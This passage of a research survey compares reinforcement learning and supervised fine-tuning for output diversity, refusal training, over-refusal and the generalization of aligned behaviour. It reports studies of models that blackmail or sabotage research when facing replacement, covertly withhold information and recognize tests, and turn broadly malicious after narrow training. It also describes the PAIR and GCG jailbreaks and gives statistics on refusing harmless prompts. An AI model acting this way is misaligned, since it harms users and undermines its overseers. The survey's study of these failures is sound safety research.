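How much the loss of diversity matters depends on whether someone can pick out the correct answer from a model's samples. A program that checks proofs or runs tests can do this, so pass@k is a realistic measure of performance where such a program exists. Without a checker, one option is to take the most frequent answer. In the Olmo 3 experiments, choosing the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, and its answers were so alike that extra samples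 added almost nothing.

### Rewarding quality and variety together

Li and colleagues changed the reward with a method called DARLING. It uses a classifier to group the sampled answers by meaning, then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If only two of four jokes use the same pun, those two each keep two thirds of their score, and the other two keep all of theirs. The table shows results on open-ended prompts. The win rate measures quality as judged by GPT-4o, and the last column is the average number of answers with distinct meanings.

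| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | None | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | GRPO | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DARLING | 80.4 | 4.26 |

In competition mathematics, DARLING beat GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model by 3.5 points at one attempt per problem and 7.6 points at 128 attempts. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the margins were 1.9 and 10.2 points. Li and colleagues think rewarding variety also improves quality because it helps the model explore during training.

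Part of DARLING's improvement comes from omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, rather than from the variety reward. That change alone raised GRPO's win rate with the 8-billion-parameter model from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half of DARLING's lead, but barely affected the number of distinct answers. The measure of variety also matters. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, the model learned to switch languages or comment on the difficulty of the mathematics problem.

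*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports weaker results for DARLING with another model, Qwen3-8B. With the original training recipe, average variety in meaning on four open-ended tests rose from 0.164 to 0.229, while general accuracy barely changed, from 62.9% to 62.7%. With a different mixture of prompts, variety reached 0.312 but accuracy fell to 57.9%. The comparison comes from the developers of MoDA, a competing method, who may have tuned it more carefully than DARLING.

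MoDA assigns the model a role number ("role 1", "role 2" and so on) and rewards each role's answer for differing in meaning from its nearest neighbor, if the answer passes a quality threshold. Without a role number, the model answers normally, so the same model can give either a single reliable answer or a varied set. MoDA raised variety to 0.419 and general accuracy to 73.2%. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training.

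MoDA's gains were uneven, however. When Qwen3-8B used its thinking mode, variety rose much further, from 0.174 to 0.695, but average accuracy rose by only 1 point, and the quality score on one open-ended test fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In one example, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times when asked for a book that often appears in lists of the best. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*), and some of the six fit the request less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

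*SAGE* (2026) reports that changing the reference distribution in the KL penalty consistently improves both pass@1 and pass@k on difficult mathematics. Together with DARLING and BBG, this is good evidence that learning from rewards doesn't inherently trade variety for quality. The common RL objective doesn't reward a model for being able to answer in more than one good way.

### Situations that call for a less common answer

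A model that gives much the same answer every time does well in an unforeseen situation if that answer happens to be suitable. If it isn't, sampling more answers helps little, because most of them repeat the mistake. Karouzos and colleagues saw this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, where taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate. Low diversity also limits later training, because RL can't reinforce a suitable response that the model never produces.

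A user could instead ask explicitly for a different approach, but narrow training can make such requests less effective too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday decisions where two cultural values, such as individual choice and group loyalty, favor different reasonable actions. Each training run rewarded or demonstrated only the actions favored by one of the two values. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

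With all three methods, the models began to choose the trained side by default, and as training continued they became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side. Both effects extended to questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of training. Some models that no longer chose the opposing option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training.

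The models failed mostly because they had become worse at recognizing which action matched the requested value, not because they refused. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of their ability to follow the instruction, while mostly preserving the default that the earlier training had taught. Developers normally train on many objectives at once, so the effect may be smaller in deployed models. But the effect appeared with SFT, DPO and RLHF, so choosing RL over SFT would not by itself prevent it.

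## Safety behavior trained by reward and by example

Only a few studies have trained the same safety behavior with both RL and SFT and then tested it outside the training data. Most concern refusal, and test whether a model declines to help with a crime but still answers an innocent question. RL usually does better in these comparisons, but its advantage is often smaller than the difference in results between two sets of SFT examples. The studies that test behavior furthest from the training data, in agents that could take harmful actions, mostly use SFT.

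### The same harmful prompts, two methods

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the methods on reasoning models, which can be less safe than ordinary chat models. For example, turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode lowered its safety score on questions about deception from 0.90 to 0.71 out of 1.

The SFT training used STAR-1, a dataset of about 1,000 safety prompts with reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1. The RL training used the same prompts, but the model wrote its own answers and a reward model scored them. The evaluation used two collections of harmful requests. AttaQ covers seven categories of harm, and another reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench covers 314 specific risks, and its score is the share of requests that the model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o. The table also includes SFT on two other safety datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1.

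| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5 | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RL, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
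| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT, SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT, STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL, STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

RL beat SFT with STAR-1 data by 0.02 to 0.03 on AttaQ and by 0.07 on AIR-Bench. Changing the SFT dataset made a much larger difference. SafeChain did not make the DeepSeek model safer and made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe, so a comparison that used only SafeChain would have shown a very large advantage for RL. The evidence that RL better preserves reasoning is also weak when SFT uses good data. RL's average lead on AIME 2024 is less than one problem out of 30, and RL slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond.

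The effect of SFT also depended on whether the examples suited the model. SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of the DeepSeek model by 0.39 but that of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model benefited because both it and the dataset derive from DeepSeek-R1. They found that the DeepSeek model gave the STAR-1 text higher probability than Granite did, which supports this explanation. Granite also started with a higher score, so it had less room to improve, although the DeepSeek model overtook it. RL did better than SFT on Granite in most categories of harm, as one would expect if poor fit was the problem, since RL used Granite's own answers.

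The two methods used the same starting models and prompts but learned from different information. SFT had about 1,000 worked answers, while a reward model scored every new answer during RL. The tests were also fairly close to the training data, since they used new harmful requests but no deliberate attempts to get around the model's training. Neither safety benchmark includes harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench.

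### Refusals that spread too far

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests can start refusing harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how this depends on the training data in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They applied SFT and RL to the same starting model, a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely refuses anything, so their results also allow a comparison of the two methods. The SFT data paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The RL runs used the same requests with PPO, a rule-based reward and a KL penalty.

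They tried two sets of harmless requests: Alpaca, which has about 22,000 general instructions, and 248 requests made by removing the harmful part of each harmful training request. For instance, "Explain the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet" becomes a question about retrieving office documents legally. In the table, Sorry-Bench and HEx-PHI contain harmful requests, and the other columns contain harmless ones. Koala is a set of everyday dialogue prompts, and the harmless part of JailbreakBench imitates the form of harmful requests. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in every column.

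| Training | Harmless data | Sorry-Bench, answered | HEx-PHI, answered | School mathematics, refused | Koala, refused | JailbreakBench, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.7 | 84.6 | 0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| SFT | Alpaca | 1.4 | 0 | 95.8 | 57.2 | 96 |
| RL | Alpaca | 8.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 67 |
| SFT | Matched requests | 8.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 21.1 | 56 |
| RL | Matched requests | 25.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 4.4 | 18 |

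With Alpaca, SFT produced a model that refused 96% of school mathematics problems. RL produced one that refused none and declined harmful requests nearly as well as the SFT model. This is the clearest case of RL keeping a safety behavior closer to its intended scope than SFT did. The SFT result is extreme, though, and may depend on how heavily the training weighted refusals.

Training on better data, the 248 matched requests, cut SFT's refusal rate on mathematics to 1% and removed most of its gap with RL there. RL still refused far fewer of the everyday and JailbreakBench prompts, but it also answered more of the harmful prompts, so part of its advantage is a greater willingness to answer. RL trained on Alpaca and SFT trained on the matched requests were about equally safe on Sorry-Bench. In that comparison, RL refused fewer everyday prompts but more of those that resemble harmful ones, so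 neither method was clearly better.

Xue and colleagues scored refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a refusal worded differently counted as an answer. If RL taught the model to refuse in more varied language, the table understates its safety.

They attribute over-refusal to the harmless language that harmful requests also contain. After SFT on a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, the model may associate "create a video" or even "can you help me" with refusal. To test this, they gave the SFT model the harmful requests with the harm removed. It refused 71% of them, compared with 4% before training. Refusals fell to 45% as they rewrote these requests to resemble the originals less. They did not repeat this test with RL.

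### Rewarding the decision but not the reasoning

A model can reason about whether a request is harmful before it answers. Developers usually teach this by SFT on written examples, but a method from 2025 rewards only the final decision. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, instruct the model to assess the request inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. Each training prompt has a label, harmful or harmless, and a program checks whether the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. The reward is

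$$R = \begin{cases} r_f F + r_a D & \text{for a harmful prompt,} \\ r_f F - r_a D + H & \text{for a harmless prompt.} \end{cases}$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the output has the required format, and $D$ is 1 if the model declined. The constants $r_f$ and $r_a$ set the size of each reward. $H$ is a bonus from a helpfulness reward model for answers that are better than the average of the group sampled for that prompt, and is zero for refusals and below-average answers. The reward does not grade the safety reasoning, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede a correct decision.

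The comparison methods include direct refusal, which trains a model on generic refusals, and SCoT, which trains it on written examples of safety reasoning. The table shows the percentage success rates of three kinds of jailbreak, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. WildGuardTest is a fixed set of prompts, PAIR uses another language model to repeatedly reword a harmful request, and GCG searches for strings of characters that make a model comply. The last column shows the percentage of harmless prompts the model answered from a set designed to resemble harmful ones.

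| Model | Training | WildGuardTest | PAIR | GCG | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 31.6 | 67.7 | 49.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Direct refusal | 18.5 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | SCoT | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AlphaAlign | 6.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 27.1 | 44.4 | 11.0 | 96.3 |
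| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Direct refusal | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SCoT | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaAlign | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 93.1 |

AlphaAlign matched or beat both imitation methods in every column. Its lead was large on the smaller model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, all three methods stopped nearly every attack, and AlphaAlign differed mainly in refusing fewer harmless prompts. Its training took fewer than 200 steps, but it lowered the school mathematics score of a third model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by 8.3 points.

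These tests lie further from the training data than those in *Beyond SFT*, because the attacks disguise the harmful request. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. AlphaAlign's reward penalizes refusals of harmless prompts and adds a bonus for helpful answers. The instruction to assess safety first may also help without any training.

AlphaAlign also applied the safety reward alone to Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, with no examples of safety reasoning. The model became safer than Alibaba's chat version, and it refused fewer harmless prompts as training continued. AlphaAlign concludes that the model had already learned to recognize harmful requests during pretraining, and that training only had to reward it for using that knowledge. This would also explain why training with just one label per prompt carried over to disguised requests.

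### Why a fixed refusal is easily overwritten

A safety behavior also has to last through later training. Developers often fine-tune a finished model on new tasks, and even harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this fragility to how similar the refusals are to one another. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". Among answers to harmless requests, the most common opening accounted for about 1%.

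They argue that a fixed refusal is an outlier, a string the model would otherwise rarely write and that hardly depends on the request. To test this, they trained a model on harmful prompts with one of three kinds of answer: the same refusal every time, the same unrelated sentence every time, or a safe answer written for that prompt. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast. Within about 100 steps it reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful prompts it had not seen.

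A model trained to give a fixed refusal therefore generalizes very well to new harmful prompts, but so does a model trained to give an irrelevant sentence. Both have learned to detect a kind of prompt and produce a string. Learning such an unlikely string also requires large updates. On a small batch of prompts, the gradient was eight times as large for the fixed refusal as for the prompt-specific answers.

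In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each kind of answer persisted through later training. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 more harmless ones. The prompt-specific answers explained why each request was harmful and suggested something else. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench, a separate set of 520 harmful requests.

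| Base model | Safe answers in training | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt-specific | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompt-specific | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt-specific | 35.1 | 60.6 |

Models trained on prompt-specific answers were safer both before and after the later training. They finished safer partly because they started safer, and Qwen lost more points with prompt-specific answers (30) than with fixed refusals (26). But all three models kept a larger share of their safe answers when trained on prompt-specific answers. The difference was clearer when the later training was on school mathematics. Llama trained on fixed refusals kept about a quarter of its refusals (its rate fell from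 60.6% to 16.2%), while Llama trained on prompt-specific answers kept about half (67.7% to 34.2%).

The prompts, the number of examples and the later training were the same for both kinds of answer, but the answers differed in length as well as naturalness. Refusals averaged 71 words from the prompt-specific model and 17 from the fixed-refusal model. A narrower test used DPO with safe answers sampled from the model itself. After further training, 58.6% of answers were harmful when DPO had used the safe answers the model found most probable, compared with 65.8% when it had used the least probable ones. This supports the idea that training on familiar text has a longer-lasting effect, but the difference is modest.

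None of these experiments used online RL. Research on forgetting suggests that sampling answers from the model should avoid text to which the model assigns low probability, but the sampled answers may still not depend on the request. AlphaAlign's checker, for example, rewards stock phrases, although the reasoning before them can vary. Learning from preferences also does not, by itself, ensure that refusals survive later fine-tuning. A Mistral chat model gave harmful answers 0.06% of the time after ordinary safety DPO, but 75% of the time after further SFT on 10,000 harmless examples.

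### Reasoning practice can weaken refusals

Training unrelated to safety can also change how a model responds to harmful requests, as Ren and colleagues found with SFT on mathematics. They measured the effect with HEx-PHI, using GPT-4.1 to identify fully harmful answers. In the table, "excuses" means that a rule-based search found text justifying an answer, for instance by saying the information was for educational purposes. The figures are percentages for Qwen3-14B-Base.

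| SFT data | Harmful answers | Responses with excuses |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 53.7 | 67.3 |

The two datasets differed only in the long reasoning, so that reasoning must account for most of the increase. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to persist through obstacles and came to treat its reluctance as another obstacle. During training with long reasoning, the rates of excuses and harmful answers rose together (correlation 0.98), but this doesn't prove that the excuses caused the harmful answers.

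The experiment shows that SFT can weaken safety through what the model learns from the examples as well as through forgetting, so a method that forgets less would not necessarily prevent this. It doesn't show whether RL on mathematics would also have weakened safety, because the supplementary GRPO comparison did not measure safety. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO barely changed an average score that included two safety tests, but they used shorter tasks and chat models that already had safety training.

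### From conversation to action

Refusing a written request is fairly simple, but a model acting as an agent may find an opportunity to do harm that nobody asked for. In tests of agentic misalignment, a language model works inside a fictional company and learns that someone plans to replace it or that its goal is under threat. It could then protect itself through a harmful act such as blackmail.

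Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took such actions, although the company had trained them extensively with RLHF. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but the safety behavior learned through RL did not extend reliably to agents, much as training on BabyAI failed to help agents in an online store.

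The researchers substantially reduced agentic misalignment with a small change to the RL environments. They added tool descriptions to the existing conversations and made the system prompts more varied. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them. Lin and colleagues found something similar with SFT in Sokoban, where varying the instructions stopped the model from ignoring them.

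Most of the experiments used SFT because it was a quick way to test many variants of a dataset. Each run fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, and the score was the average rate of harmful actions in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

| SFT data | Size (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model avoids the harmful action | 30 million | 15% |
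| Similar scenarios, model also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of avoiding the harmful action in very similar scenarios had surprisingly little effect. The model improved more when the training answers also explained why one course of action was better. To get these answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions when it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training.

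The advice data resembled the test least, because the user rather than the model faced the dilemma, and the model only gave thoughtful advice in conversation. Training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behavior. The quality of the answers mattered most. As a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document about how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

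Kutasov and colleagues found that training on carefully improved answers worked better than training on ordinary answers from the model, even when both showed the correct action. Learning from the model's own answers was therefore not enough. Such on-policy data may protect what a model already does well, but the aim here was to change the model's behavior.

A good score on the tested scenarios was also a weak sign of good behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic scenarios like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the synthetic scenarios.

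The study provides little evidence on whether reward or imitation generalizes better. Kutasov and colleagues also used the same prompts for RL, rewarding aligned behavior, and describe the effects as similar. If so, the choice of situations and the quality of the answers mattered more than the training method. The evidence comes from a company testing its own models in invented scenarios. Other failures remain, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models from that year sabotaging code and assisting fraud when acting as agents.

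### Recipes that use both methods

Developers often train models for safety with both SFT and RL, which makes it hard to credit either one with the result. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, is an early example. OpenAI first used SFT on examples in which a model reasons about a written safety policy before answering. It then used RL with a reward model that was given the policy.

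In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported using this approach to train the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information from a user. Covert actions became much rarer, including in held-out tests unlike the training data. But the researchers cautioned that the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which could explain part of the improvement. Because the training combined SFT and RL, the improvement can't be attributed to RL alone.

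In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what the SFT stage can do by itself. They trained two Qwen models on conversations that followed a written specification of good behavior, with the reasoning included, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment. They then tested each model as an email agent that discovers it may be replaced. The training conversations were single exchanges without tools, so the test was far from the training data. The table shows the average rate of harmful actions.

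| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

SFT with reasoning helped one model far more than the other. The lowest rates came from adding an earlier stage of training on synthetic documents about the specification and the reasons behind it. The SFT after this stage did not need written reasoning. On Qwen3-32B, SFT with reasoning caught up when given much more data, up to 80,000 examples, and both approaches came close to zero, so the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed.

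Li and colleagues showed why the documents matter in a toy experiment. They first trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same statements of these preferences. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The SFT examples were identical, so they can't explain why the two copies extended different values to new subjects.

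The content of the specification mattered too. When the specification contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Splitting the rules into more detailed ones reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind them reduced it to 2%.

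## Does better task performance imply that aligned behavior transfers?

The research on RL and SFT seems to offer some hope that aligned behavior will carry over to situations not seen in training. The argument has three premises:

1. Abilities trained by RL survive a change of conditions better than abilities trained by SFT.
2. Models learn aligned behavior in the same way as they learn abilities.
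3. Deployment differs from training in the ways that researchers have tested.

If all three are true, aligned behavior trained by RL should carry over to deployment better than aligned behavior trained by SFT, but it could still carry over badly. The agents that Xi and colleagues trained by RL improved only slightly in unfamiliar environments, and a safety behavior that transferred so weakly would be of little use.

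The premise about abilities is only partly true. RL usually scored higher than SFT on unfamiliar inputs when both learned from the same narrow source, but much of its lead disappeared when SFT had varied prompts, written reasoning or more answers. The other two premises matter more, because without them we can't infer anything about aligned behavior from results on card or mathematics tasks.

### An agent that kept its skill and missed the coin

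Training can teach a model both how to act effectively and what to aim at, and one can carry over to new conditions without the other. The classic demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used PPO to train small neural networks on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers placed it randomly in testing, the agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

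Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent earns little reward under new conditions because it acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the intended one. Their formal definition requires that a mixture of reward-maximizing agents explain the agent's actions better than a mixture of unoptimized policies does. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead.

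A success rate alone can't distinguish the two failures. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it quite often. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every training level, so that reward didn't favor learning one over the other. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. The training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy that accompanies the reward in training but not in the test. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the real goal or that give more frequent feedback.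 In one maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, which left open whether color or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

More variety helps if it separates the goal from the proxy. The CoinRun levels already varied widely in layout, but that wasn't enough. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), from another group, replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere at test time.

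The Sokoban models that ignored renamed commands show that SFT has the same weakness. In both cases, two rules fit the training data equally well, and the model learned the wrong one. RL preserves skills better, but that doesn't prevent this problem and can make the result worse. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that simply fails.

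These agents were small networks trained only on their game. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people value, so it might need fewer examples to learn the intended goal. But it has also learned many other behaviors that could earn the same reward.

### One model with two policies

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) studies what RL does to a model that already contains competing policies. The researchers built a model with two invented policies. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B. "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels, and each answer begins with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which policy was active.

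They first trained Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, with SFT on 1,500 examples, half from each policy, to answer as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. Then they ran RL on 480 questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers.

| Stage | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Answers given as Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT on both policies | 0.40 | 0.40 | About half |
| After RL on A | 0.63 | 0 | Nearly all |

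The model had not lost the knowledge it needed for B, since the questions were the same. It refused because it now always answered as Alice. RL on B had the opposite effect, so training on either set destroyed performance on the other. (Accuracy on A should have doubled when Alice's share did. It didn't because the main evaluation always took the most probable token, which exaggerates small imbalances. In a preliminary run with ordinary sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.)

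Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with an idealized model that mixes $N$ fixed policies:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

RL changes only the scores $\eta_i$, and through them the weights $w_i$. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training prompts, the whole mixture earns $\bar R = \sum_i w_i r_i$. Taking the gradient of $\bar R$ gives the rate at which each score changes:

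$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

A policy's score rises if it earns more than the average reward, regardless of how it behaves on B. Suppose Alice is right on 60% of the A questions and Bob always refuses them. With equal weights, the average reward is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate.

They prove two results about this process, assuming that the rewards are not all equal. First, the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest training reward goes to zero. Second, if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight keeps gaining weight relative to the other. The second result resembles the way small RL steps tend to favor answers that are already common, which contributes to the loss of output diversity.

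Ties in training reward matter most for alignment, because a model that behaves well everywhere can earn the same training reward as one that behaves well only in training. If there were a third policy, Carol, that answered correctly under both labels, RL on A would eliminate Bob, but it would favor Carol over Alice only if Carol had started with more weight. Barzdukas and colleagues included no such policy, so once RL had selected Alice, the model was certain to fail on B.

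They acknowledge that they built the model to fail and don't expect it to closely resemble natural failures. They present it as proof that a model can succeed in training without generalizing. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often real training goes wrong in this way. It also isn't evidence against RL in particular. In the idealized model, SFT on correct answers to the A questions would select Alice too, because Bob never answers them correctly.

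The pattern also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when A and B were two different collections of questions. In a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, each policy answered under three labels and refused under the other three. RL on A, D and F raised accuracy on those labels to about 60% and cut accuracy on B, C and E to zero.

### Bad behavior spreads as well

Alice's good behavior did not extend beyond the training data. Other trained behavior can spread far beyond it, including harmful behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that RL can cause it too.

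OpenAI researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or bad advice on health, law or car maintenance, one area at a time. They then asked the resulting models 44 questions designed to bring out misaligned behavior, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. RL in many of these areas produced significant misalignment. In their written reasoning, some models adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

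An SFT example contains a whole answer, so a model could pick up a malicious character from its details, whereas a reward is a single number with far less information. Wang and colleagues take their result as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it internally and training only has to activate it.

Wang and colleagues also trained a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, with no safety training. RL on wrong answers made this version substantially more misaligned than it made the ordinary one. In their SFT experiments, prior safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because RL learns from that model's own answers. This is consistent with the finding that RL keeps a model closer to its original behavior, and with the tie in the mixture model, where the starting weights decide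 the outcome. Staying close to the original behavior helps alignment only if that behavior was good.

The contrast between the methods is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the SFT experiments used GPT-4o and the RL experiments used o3-mini. The RL models also became less coherent as training went on, so the researchers evaluated the latest checkpoint that stayed within set limits on incoherence.

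Emergent misalignment is not inevitable. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used SFT to train 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models became broadly misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in one run. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have prevented it with at least 90% of the task learned. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most of their SFT runs, misalignment rose steadily as the loss on the narrow training data fell, so stopping early would also mean learning less. Neither study tested RL.

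### Rewarding good behavior directly

If bad behavior can spread from one area to many, good behavior might too, which would support the premise that aligned behavior generalizes as abilities do. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., OpenAI, 2026) tested this by replacing 5% of the data in an ordinary RL run with invented conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm, and openness to correction. The baseline model was trained on standard data alone with the same amount of computation. For a third model, the researchers replaced the same 5% with conversations about health only, then tested it on other subjects.

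| Training conversations | Tests | Improved | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve subject areas | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 19 | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

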